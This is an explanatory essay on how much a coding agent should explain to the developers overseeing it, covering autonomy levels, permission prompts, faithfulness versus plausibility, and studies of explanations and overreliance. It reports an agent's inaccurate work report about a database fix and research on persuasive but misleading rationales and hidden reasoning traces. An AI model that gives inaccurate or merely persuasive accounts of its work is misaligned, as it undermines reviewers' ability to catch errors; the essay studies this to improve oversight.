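# How Much an AI Coding Agent Should Explain to the People Overseeing It

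## What a coding agent explains, and why it explains most when a human decides

A coding agent is a language model that plans, edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with such agents; 79% used Claude Code and about half used Codex. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the loop as gathering context, acting and checking the result, with each result informing the next step. Each action, such as reading a file or running a command, is a tool call. The software around the model records these calls. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool use and result to a log on the developer's machine.

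The agent also writes for people when it proposes plans, asks for permission, comments on its progress and reports at the end. A rationale is any reason it states for a choice, whether before, during or after acting. Explanation depth is how much reasoning and detail a human sees by default, which is separate from how much the software records. The tool's maker or the team that configures it has to set this depth. Past some point, which researchers call information overload, adding more material lowers the quality of a reviewer's decisions. A missing explanation can contribute to overreliance, meaning that people accept the agent's output when it is wrong, but so can a persuasive one. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a proposal for an oversight interface inside code editors, treats the problem as one of selection, since a developer cannot usefully watch everything but needs to see whatever bears on the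 decision to step in.

### A database bug, from request to report

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded conversations between developers and agents. A developer reported errors about missing database tables, which have to be created before a program can query them. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables and said they would now exist in time. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only after the developer challenged it, and found that the routine discarded every block of SQL, the language used to create the tables, because each block began with a comment.

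Suppose the developer had also asked for a plan first and kept the permission prompts on.

The request would be a sentence or two asking the agent to fix the server's error about missing tables. That leaves open, for example, whether the database already holds data worth keeping, and whether the server should create the tables at every start or someone should create them once. Before changing anything, the agent could state how it interprets the request, and the developer could correct that interpretation while there is no work to undo.

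The agent next proposes a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands but normally cannot edit the source code until the developer approves a plan. Here the plan might be to call the existing set-up routine before the programs that need the tables start. The obvious alternative is a migration script, which developers run once to change a database's structure. A useful rationale would compare the two and state the agent's assumption that the routine works. The developer can approve the plan and let the agent run, approve it but review each edit, send it back with instructions, or open it in a text editor and rewrite it.

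The agent then starts making tool calls to search for the error message, open the start-up file, find the routine, make its edit and run some tests. Between calls it can write a line about what it has found and what it will do next, and the developer decides whether to let it carry on. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers watched the agent's output and intervened when they needed to. For this bug, it would have been most useful for the agent to state whether it had run the routine or had only put its name into the code.

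The agent may try to run the set-up routine against a live database, triggering a permission prompt, which asks a human to approve one action before it runs. The developer then needs to know only which database the command touches, what it changes, and whether anyone can undo it. The last point matters more than it may seem, because Claude Code can restore files from snapshots but, as Anthropic warns, cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases. Whether a prompt appears depends on the settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a preset in which Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, and asks only before editing files outside it or using the network.

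The developer sees the finished edit as a diff, a line-by-line display of what a code change adds and removes. In a team, the diff is usually part of a pull request, a proposed change with a description that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the shared code. A diff containing only the new calls would look right, because the calls were real and in a sensible place, and the fault was inside the routine they called. A description of what happened when the agent restarted the server would therefore help the reviewer decide whether to merge, but one that merely restated the diff ("adds schema initialisation at start-up") would not.

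The last kind of explanation is the work report, in which the agent tells a human what it did and what it established. The agent in SWE-chat wrote, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The developer could trust that claim or check it by restarting the server, and the restart showed whether it was true.

### When the agent produces a rationale, and for whom

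When a coding agent explains an action before taking it, the person overseeing it can still prevent the action. Agents do this in plans, clarifying questions and the justifications in permission prompts. These are all requests in a sense, so the agent has something to gain from sounding reasonable.

A coding agent produces two kinds of text while it works. One is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which the model generates for itself before it answers or acts. Developers rarely see the original. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on its models, explains that no setting returns the raw trace, that a different model writes any summary a programmer receives, and that on newer models even the summary is hidden by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same policy. Seeing only a summary can reduce monitorability, which is how well an observer can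 predict or detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning trace, because the summary may omit the step the observer wanted to see. The other kind of text is the short progress note between tool calls, which the agent writes for people. OpenAI has programmers label these notes as commentary so that the software does not mistake them for the final answer.

After finishing its work, an agent may explain it in a report, a pull request description or an answer to a developer who asks why. Some of these explanations are reconstructions. *Beyond Autocomplete* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotLens, an add-on that explains an agent's changes once the agent has finished. A side panel first describes what changed in each file. If the developer wants to know why, a new AI analysis compares the change with the rest of the codebase and lists the existing code that probably guided it, the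 conventions it follows and some alternatives. Ye and colleagues had not yet tested the design on users. It could well help somebody judge a change, but the analysis infers reasons from the finished code and the codebase. The agent may have had other reasons, or none that anyone could put into a sentence.

Agents also read these reports. Yang and colleagues point out that when work spans several sessions, an agent resuming it in a fresh session depends on the record of what came before, so a wrong claim in one report can become a premise of later work.

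### Convincing, faithful, accurate

People can easily confuse whether a rationale is convincing, whether it gives the real reason, and whether it describes the work correctly.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's decision. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it gives the judge confidence in reasoning that did not take place. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model got the answer right.

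Report accuracy is a separate property: whether the record of tool calls and results supports the claims in a work report. Yang and colleagues confusingly call inaccurate reports "unfaithful". They fault a claim if the record contradicts it, or if it goes beyond what the record can support, even if it turns out to be true. Accuracy also differs from success, since an agent can accurately report an unfinished task or misdescribe how it finished one.

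The sentence about the database tables shows that a convincing explanation can be inaccurate. It named the components involved and gave a mechanism, but it was wrong about what the added calls would do. It may still have been faithful, since the agent quite possibly added the calls for the reason it gave. An explanation can also describe the work accurately but give a false reason for it. For example, an agent might list every edit and test correctly, then say it chose start-up initialisation "for simplicity" when it actually did so because of a similar pattern in a file it had read earlier.

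A sceptical reader can check a report's accuracy by comparing it with the log or restarting the server, but nobody can look up the true reason for a decision in the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers assess faithfulness only through indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

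### Five levels of autonomy

How much of this text a human needs depends on what the human still has to decide. An autonomy level describes how much the agent may do before the human decides. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role that remains for the user. It works through one request, a study of the economic impact of generative AI, at all five levels with the same model, tools and computer. This supports the paper's main claim that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. For example, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before every step. The database bug can also be worked through at all five levels.

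| Human's role | Who plans | The database bug at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human | The developer hunts for the fault and writes the fix; the agent explains an error message or suggests a line when asked |
| Collaborator | Both | The agent drafts a plan and the developer edits it; the developer repairs the routine while the agent writes tests, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
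| Consultant | The agent, with advice | The agent does the work but asks whether existing data must survive and which approach the developer prefers |
| Approver | The agent | The agent picks the start-up fix itself and stops only for a password or for consent to a risky command |
| Observer | The agent | The agent diagnoses, repairs and deploys; the developer can read the activity log or shut the agent down |

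The scale descends from much older ones, beginning with a ten-level scale of automation for undersea vehicles, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to sort companies' own agents by risk. When Wu and colleagues tried the five roles in a pilot, participants found them slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. The role names are also easy to misread, because in another scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets beside this one, "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI instead of the human. An AI consultant acts only when a human calls on it, but when the human is the consultant, the agent runs the project.

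Actual products span more than one level. In Claude Code's plan mode, the developer is a collaborator if they rewrite the plan themselves and a consultant if they tell the agent what to change. One keystroke can then switch the session to auto mode, where a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the human. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default. Auto mode puts the developer somewhere between approver and observer, because they see few prompts but can still interrupt and redirect the agent, which a pure observer cannot do. The Codex preset that asks only about the network and outside files fits the approver level fairly well.

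### What a deciding human needs from a rationale

At the lower levels, an explanation informs a decision that someone is about to make. It can do this in four ways, each of which calls for different content.

A developer choosing between creating the tables at every start and creating them once with a migration script needs a comparison of the two. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on a well-known survey by Miller of how people explain things to one another, which found that explanations are contrastive, meaning they tell the listener why one thing happened rather than another. The rationale for a choice between options therefore has to name the rejected option, the consideration that separates the two, and the consequences of choosing wrongly. "Start-up initialisation is good practice" supports a decision already made but doesn't help the developer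 make one.

Often, though, the agent does not know what the developer wants. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way (65%), had picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Fewer developers intervened over risky commands (34%). The survey did not aim for a representative sample, but the ordering is suggestive, and 57% also wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) quotes a developer whose problem had "thousands of ways" to solve it, and whose agent switched between them until the project was a mess. In this situation, it helps if the agent lists its open questions and its assumptions, such as that the database is empty or that the fix may run at every start, so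 that the developer can reject any that are wrong. How the agent arrived at them matters much less. Sometimes the developer has not decided what they want until the agent asks. A developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) said that planning showed them which technical decisions they had to make before there was any code.

Developers can also learn from explanations how an agent usually works. Feng and colleagues note that at the collaborator level, a user who knows the agent's strengths and weaknesses can decide which jobs to keep. The agent's rationale should therefore show its usual practices, such as which conventions it follows and what it checks before it declares something fixed. If an agent once explained, "I assumed the existing routine worked because the code compiled," its user would learn that its later reports may rest on the same kind of assumption.

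*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), which discusses user experience with systems such as service robots, holds that a lesson of this kind does not have to be true. Its purpose is to close the gap between what the user expected and what the system did, and an explanation the user will accept may do this better than the real one, provided it plausibly accounts for the behaviour in situations where people are likely to see it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* takes nearly the opposite view and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because the person asking wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it. The second position looks stronger for a coding agent. A convenient explanation of a household robot may hold up for years of ordinary use, but a developer relies on their understanding of the agent in unusual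 cases, where an explanation that merely fitted past behaviour is most likely to fail.

Finally, someone has to answer for the result. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which looked at workplace AI in general, found workers who had become the "explainer-of-record" for an AI system's decisions and needed reasons they could repeat to a customer. The finding was not about developers, but a developer who merges an agent's pull request is in a similar position when a colleague, or someone investigating an outage, asks why the change went in. A rationale for this purpose must make sense to a person who never saw the session. It should state the requirement the change serves, the evidence that it works and the risks the developer knowingly accepted. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator level for high-stakes work partly because accountability is hard to establish when the user was hardly involved.

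Higher autonomy removes most occasions for explanation. An approver no longer picks the approach. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the agent at that level displays its plan for transparency without seeking comment, and an observer decides only whether to switch the agent off. Someone is still responsible for the work at every level and still needs a true account of it. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) argues that people who interact less with agents need more explanation. It mainly asks for provenance and uncertainty, meaning which part of the system did what and how sure it was. A person who was not there at the time needs this information, which is different from the case for one option over another. For the finished database fix, it would be a line or two on whether the agent restarted the server and what it saw.

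## When an explanation is worth the reviewer's time

A developer can read two lines about a server restart in a few seconds, but ten paragraphs on the design of the start-up code take several minutes, and a busy developer may approve the change without reading them. Researchers have long hoped that explanations would stop people from accepting wrong answers from AI systems, but have mostly been disappointed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which gave people explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

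### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the effort of checking accounts for many of these failures. A person who receives an answer from an AI can do the task alone, check the answer, or accept it. Accepting takes no effort but is sometimes a mistake. An explanation makes people more likely to check only if it makes checking much easier. It adds little when people could easily do the task themselves, or when following the explanation takes as much work as doing the task. In one earlier reading-comprehension experiment, for example, working through the AI's written argument took about as much effort as reading the passage.

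To test the idea, the researchers asked 731 online workers to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. When it was wrong, its supposed route to the exit went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

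The first experiment compared suggested maze exits with and without a highlighted route. In small mazes, the highlight made no difference. In medium mazes, the researchers expected a benefit but did not find a reliable one. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. The second experiment used written directions ("left, up, right") that people had to trace through the maze. They accepted more wrong exits with these than with the highlight, and about as many as with no explanation. A small exploratory experiment then made the mistakes obvious by either ending the highlight at the wall or turning it blue past the wall. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version accepted a wrong exit.

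In the fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the fifth, they chose repeatedly between full pay with only a suggestion and lower pay with a suggestion and an explanation. The software adjusted the lower pay towards the point where they had no preference. They gave up more money for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlight than for written directions.

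The pay result is the best evidence that people choose whether to check, because only the reward changed. The blue line may work just because it is hard to miss, without anyone choosing to check. The mazes also favoured explanations, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, because a wrong answer always came with a visibly impossible route. Errors in a coding agent's rationale are rarely so visible, as the sentence about the database tables showed. Helena Vasconcelos said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few explanation techniques that take much less work to check than doing the task by hand.

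Software teams have a further difficulty that the mazes did not, because the person who spends time reviewing may not be the one who has to deal with an outage.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. They count a decision as improved only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. A rise in the person's accuracy is not enough, because if the AI is more accurate, anything that persuades the person to follow it will raise their score. A re-analysis by Guo and colleagues of an experiment on fake hotel reviews suggests how easily this can happen. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by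 7.

A useful explanation makes an answer quick to check, even if the answer was slow to find. Finding a path through a large maze takes a search, but anyone can follow a path already drawn and see whether it hits a wall. Most explanations in the research literature instead describe what influenced the AI, which may not help a reviewer check its answer. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the cheerful phrases, the highlights look reassuring even when the critic hated the film.

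Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together beat either alone. There was no such gain in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three, people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but they sorted the results after the outcomes were known, and whether an explanation enables verification is partly a matter of judgment.

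Fok and Weld's maze variants carry over well to code. A path that hits a wall shows that this route fails, but there may be another. Similarly, a failing test can expose a defect, but a passing test may miss others. To tell which of three exits is nearest, a person needs the shortest path to each. They offer this as a conjecture, but it would help explain why the rationale for a choice has to cover the rejected option too.

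Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies the argument to code review and advises teams to count an explanation as evidence only if it makes some check possible. Guo and colleagues think the argument goes too far. They argue that information can help people make better use of what they know even if it reveals nothing about whether a particular answer is right. A warning that the AI is often unreliable is one example. Similarly, a coding agent could say "I have not run this code", which doesn't show whether the code works but gives the reviewer a reason to check.

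### When the code does not show what it is for

The verifiability argument also depends on the person being able to recognise a correct answer. Anyone can recognise a correct path through a maze, but whether a code change is correct depends on what somebody wanted.

Suppose the fix for the missing tables deletes the old tables and creates new ones every time the server starts. This would wipe out customer orders if the database held them, but it would be sensible if the database held test data that the developer wanted to clear. Running the code won't show the reviewer whether the fix is appropriate, but an explanation such as "the developer asked for an empty database at each start" will, if it is true.

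Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation derived entirely from the case and the AI's answer cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can only help real people use the information they already have. But a reason that comes from the agent's conversation with the developer gives the reviewer new information. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) lists what the final diff usually omits, including failed alternatives and assumptions that were still uncertain. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) looks for intent in the conversation, the agent's plans and any linked tasks, and distinguishes it from a summary, which describes only what changed.

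Reviewers seem to want this information. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found them less willing to accept AI-written pull requests than human-written ones without further explanation, even when the automated checks had passed. This held for all eight kinds of change in the survey. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers verifying complicated logic rely less on explanations when an AI wrote the code. Both findings make sense if reviewers want an explanation of what a change is for but look elsewhere for evidence that it works.

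The evidence is less clear on whether missing intent lets more bugs through. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported spending extra effort on inadequately explained changes. They split almost evenly, 31% to 33%, on whether lost intent made them less able to review effectively.

So a reason can help by giving the reviewer the standard to check against, which Fok and Weld's argument doesn't quite cover. The reviewer still needs to check the reason, because the agent may have misread the request. A link to the developer's original message would let the reviewer do that in seconds.

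### A rule for net benefit

A simple formula can help a team decide whether to show an explanation by default:

**net benefit = p(d1 − d0)L − t**

Here *p* is the chance that a change contains a serious error, *d0* and *d1* are the shares of such errors that a reviewer catches without and with the explanation, *L* is the loss from missing one, and *t* is the time the explanation takes to read, with *L* and *t* both in minutes. The average loss per change is p(1 − d0)L without the explanation and p(1 − d1)L + t with it. The formula is the difference between the two.

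Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious error, the reviewer catches 40% of these unaided and 50% with an explanation, and each missed error takes 600 minutes to repair. Among 1,000 changes, about 50 will contain a serious error, and explanations raise the number caught from 20 to 25. Catching five more errors saves 3,000 minutes of repair, or three minutes per change, so explanations save time overall only if each takes less than three minutes to read. The table shows variations on this example; all the figures are illustrative.

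| Case | p | d0 | d1 | L | t | Net benefit per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | 5% | 40% | 50% | 600 | 3 | 0 minutes |
| Same content, shorter text | 5% | 40% | 50% | 600 | 1 | +2 minutes |
| Serious errors are rarer | 1% | 40% | 50% | 600 | 3 | −2.4 minutes |
| A miss costs ten times as much | 5% | 40% | 50% | 6,000 | 3 | +27 minutes |
| Persuasive rationale | 5% | 40% | 35% | 600 | 2 | −3.5 minutes |
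| Rationale with a runnable test | 5% | 40% | 80% | 600 | 3 | +9 minutes |

If a persuasive rationale makes the reviewer less likely to catch an error, *d1* falls below *d0* and the first term becomes negative. Shortening the text cannot fix this, because the explanation would do harm even if it took no time to read. The harm grows with the stakes. If a missed error led to 6,000 minutes of lost time, the loss in the table would grow from 3.5 minutes to 17. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found that incomplete comments raised programmers' confidence while their accuracy, if anything, fell.

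The rationale in the last row might end, "To check this, restart the server and confirm that the tables exist." The three minutes include the restart. Following that instruction would have exposed the database bug at once, however convincing the rest of the rationale was. A test can also make the review less tiring. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who judged AI-written code with the help of generated tests reported significantly lower mental load, perhaps because the tests gave them something concrete to reason about. They also had fewer code suggestions to judge, which may explain part of the effect.

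A test helps only if it would fail when the claim is false. If the agent based the test and the code on the same misunderstanding, the test may pass and give the reviewer false confidence. Some claims need a different kind of check. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests that an agent building a data pipeline might supply a short file describing the key steps, such as how it handled missing values.

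The formula ignores false alarms, which matter because most changes contain no serious error. Let *f0* be the share of sound changes that a reviewer needlessly questions without the explanation, *f1* the share with it, and *C* the minutes each query wastes. Reducing false alarms then adds a benefit of (1 − p)(f0 − f1)C. If a statement of intent cuts needless queries from 20% to 10% of sound changes, and each query takes 30 minutes to resolve, it saves 2.85 minutes per change. That is nearly as much as the gain from better detection in the break-even case, and preventing needless queries may be the main benefit of explaining intent.

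### How extra text hides errors

Using the break-even figures, each additional minute of reading has to raise the detection rate by at least 3.3 percentage points to be worth the reviewer's time. That is hard to achieve with a long explanation, even before information overload sets in.

Reviewers have limited attention, so time spent reading an explanation leaves less for the code. A developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) says, "The number of reviewers hasn't changed, and neither has the human attention available." In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) propose that people rarely think through each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. Such rules are especially tempting when an agent asks for approval repeatedly. A reviewer who has decided that "this agent's database changes are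 usually fine" may gain nothing from a careful paragraph about the latest change.

Another reason is that relevant facts get lost among irrelevant ones. The best evidence for this is a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model badly overpriced it. People who saw the formula could in principle have worked out why, but they corrected the price less than those who didn't see it.

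A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In a third, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, half the participants got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the mistake when they had no warning, but it had no significant effect on those who were warned.

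Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overwhelmed people, so they overlooked the odd layout. Anchoring could also explain the first two experiments, because participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who knew the formula guessed higher, but the harm remained when the fourth experiment dropped that step. The warning is slightly weaker evidence for their conclusion than it looks, because it also told people to take the layout into account. It may therefore have helped some people who had already noticed the third bathroom but assumed the model had handled it correctly.

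The participants were members of the public reading a table of numbers, so the effect may be larger or smaller for programmers reading an agent's prose. Prose is easier to follow than a formula and may also be easier to believe. But the danger is similar. If an agent writes eight paragraphs about its design and mentions in the sixth that it never ran the set-up routine, the reviewer may miss the one fact that matters.

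Skimming makes this more likely. A reviewer who reads the first lines of a long rationale, finds them sensible and moves on will catch only what the agent put there. An explanation can also replace the inspection it was meant to support. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce over-reliance on the system and sometimes increased it, but people finished faster. A faster review makes *t* negative in the formula, which counts as a benefit, but that benefit may not make up for the errors missed. If an explanation saves one minute per review but lowers detection from 40% to 35%, the extra missed errors take up a minute and a half.

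## Choosing the length and form of an explanation

Few experiments have varied how much explanation people see while they review code. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues ran one for *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026). They asked 34 people with programming experience, just under half of them working developers, to accept or reject nine pull requests with advice from an AI reviewer. The pull requests came from a public collection of Python algorithms, and each changed fewer than 55 lines. The project had already accepted or rejected each one.

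Each participant reviewed three pull requests at each of three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, they saw only the AI's recommendation. At the middle level, a panel beside the code also listed the AI's reasons. At the highest level, the software also highlighted the code behind each reason, and hovering over a highlight opened a longer explanation.

| What the reviewer saw | Average words of explanation | Trust, out of 5 | Decisions that agreed with the AI | Average time |
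|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0 | 3.41 | 66.67% | 164 seconds |
| Reasons in a panel | 320 | 3.77 | 89.22% | 148 seconds |
| Reasons, plus explanations attached to the code | 793 | 3.99 | 77.45% | 166 seconds |

Trust was highest with the fullest explanations, and agreement was highest with the middle level. After correction for multiple comparisons, only these two increases over no explanation are statistically significant. The drop in agreement from the middle level to the fullest could be chance, as could the differences in time.

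The AI's recommendation always matched what the project had done, so a participant who agreed with it was right by that standard. Because no participant received bad advice, the study couldn't test whether any level of explanation helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes.

Gao and colleagues suggest that longer explanations gave people more to object to. Every comment that doubted the AI's reasoning was made at the fullest level of explanation. One participant at that level found the argument plausible but thought it contradicted the verdict, and accepted a change that the AI had advised rejecting. The project had also rejected the change, so here the extra scrutiny led to the wrong decision. The suggestion is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it yet, because few participants mentioned the AI at all and a fault in the software that shuffled the tasks paired some pull requests with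 certain levels more often than with others.

Most participants probably didn't read everything at the fullest level. Reading 793 words at about 240 words a minute takes more than three minutes, even before looking at the code, but half of the reviews at that level took 130 seconds or less. So in practice, the study tested a list of reasons with further detail available on request. That may be a good design, since the detail didn't measurably lengthen reviews, but people may have trusted the AI more simply because the detail was there. They also had little reason to read carefully, because they faced no penalty for a wrong decision.

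The AI in this study was also reviewing someone else's code, and five of its nine recommendations were to reject. A coding agent that explains its own pull request nearly always recommends merging it. Its list of reasons could raise agreement just as much, which would be harmful when the change is bad.

*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports a similar increase in acceptance. In the study, 173 programmers attempted a JavaScript puzzle and then received an AI-written solution with or without comments in the code. Those who saw comments reused more of the AI's code, and experienced programmers were no less affected than beginners. Here too, every solution was correct, so the comments may have helped people understand good code, or may have made any code look more finished. Since Kaufman and colleagues found that incomplete comments raised programmers'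 confidence without raising their accuracy, a team shouldn't assume that the effect is harmless.

### Arguments for and against

A study can only test whether explanations help people reject wrong answers if it includes wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves.

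The researchers split the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues mainly report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. A reviewer instead needs the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which can be calculated from the published numbers. People who saw the trace accepted 64.5% of all answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong, so they accepted about 27 wrong answers out of every 100 answers shown. Since 50 of every 100 were wrong, people accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

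| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

(Another set of figures in the paper implies about 53% instead of 54% for the answer alone and 55% for the trace, which changes nothing important.)

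Palod and colleagues found that people who saw the trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. These people judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw both sides. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points and of right answers by far more. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive without being informative, because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. That conclusion partly fits the results for the one-sided argument but doesn't fit those for the trace.

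The paper also states that only the two-sided version led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. According to the same figures, however, the summary also did both, by smaller margins.

People accepted the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided version. But each rate in the table is based on about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven answers. The standard error of that difference is also about seven points, so chance could easily produce it. The trace's gain on right answers is a little more than two standard errors. The evidence justifies trying two-sided arguments but not yet relying on them.

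The better choice also depends on how much time mistakes waste. In the previous section's illustrative figures, 5% of changes contain a serious error, a missed error wastes 600 minutes and a needless query wastes 30. If code reviewers behaved like these participants, the trace would save 4.2 minutes per change before counting reading time, and the two-sided arguments would save 4.3. Nearly all of the trace's saving would come from fewer needless queries. If a missed error wasted 6,000 minutes, the trace would save 4.8 minutes and the two-sided arguments 24. Exam answers are a poor guide to the exact savings in code review, but arguments against a change are clearly most useful where a missed error would waste a lot of time.

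Before showing each answer, the researchers asked participants whether they could solve the problem. Some said they might with more time, which is roughly the position of a developer reviewing a colleague's code. In this group, people who saw both sides judged 64% of answers correctly, against 47% for those who saw only the answer. Among people who said they already knew the answer, those who saw only the answer did better, judging 80% correctly against 61.5% for those who saw both sides. These subgroups are small, but the second result makes sense, because a clever argument against the right answer can only mislead someone who already knows it.

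A case against an answer can also be uninformative. The researchers asked a second model for reasons why each answer might be wrong, even when the answer was right. In the paper's worked example, the answer is a correct integral, and the case against it lists possible slips, such as forgetting to halve a result, with no sign that anybody made them. The equivalent for code would be "this may fail if the database is unavailable", which is true of almost every change that touches a database. An objection such as "I did not check which blocks of SQL the set-up routine skips" is more useful, as Fok and Weld's verifiability argument would suggest, because the reviewer can settle it by reading a particular loop.

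How helpful people found an explanation was a poor guide to how well they judged the answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the trace 56.5% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly (55.8% compared with 66.7%). A confusing trace may have been a sign that the model was having trouble, and a tool that rewrites every trace into smooth prose would remove that sign.

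### Steps, diagrams and raw logs

The same reasoning can appear as a list of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a set of smaller problems. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six such layouts on 50 people recruited in university classes, using arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. The researchers kept only problems the model had solved correctly in all six layouts, then planted a single error in some of the explanations.

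People did best with plain steps, finding the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raising a false alarm on only 7.7% of sound explanations. When the explanation set out a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound explanations. Yet more participants chose this layout as their overall favourite than any other (26%, against 22% for plain steps). The layout that broke the problem into smaller ones did nearly as well as plain steps for finding errors, at 90.5%, but had the most false alarms, at 20.8%. Participants most often named it as best for locating mistakes.

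The false-alarm rates rest on few judgments. Each person judged each layout once in this part of the study, and only about half of those explanations were sound, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably the difference between two people raising a false alarm and five. The gap in finding errors between plain steps and the plan is much larger. But participants saw all six versions of the same problem, so someone who had just read a sound version could notice a changed number in another, while a code reviewer rarely has a correct version to compare.

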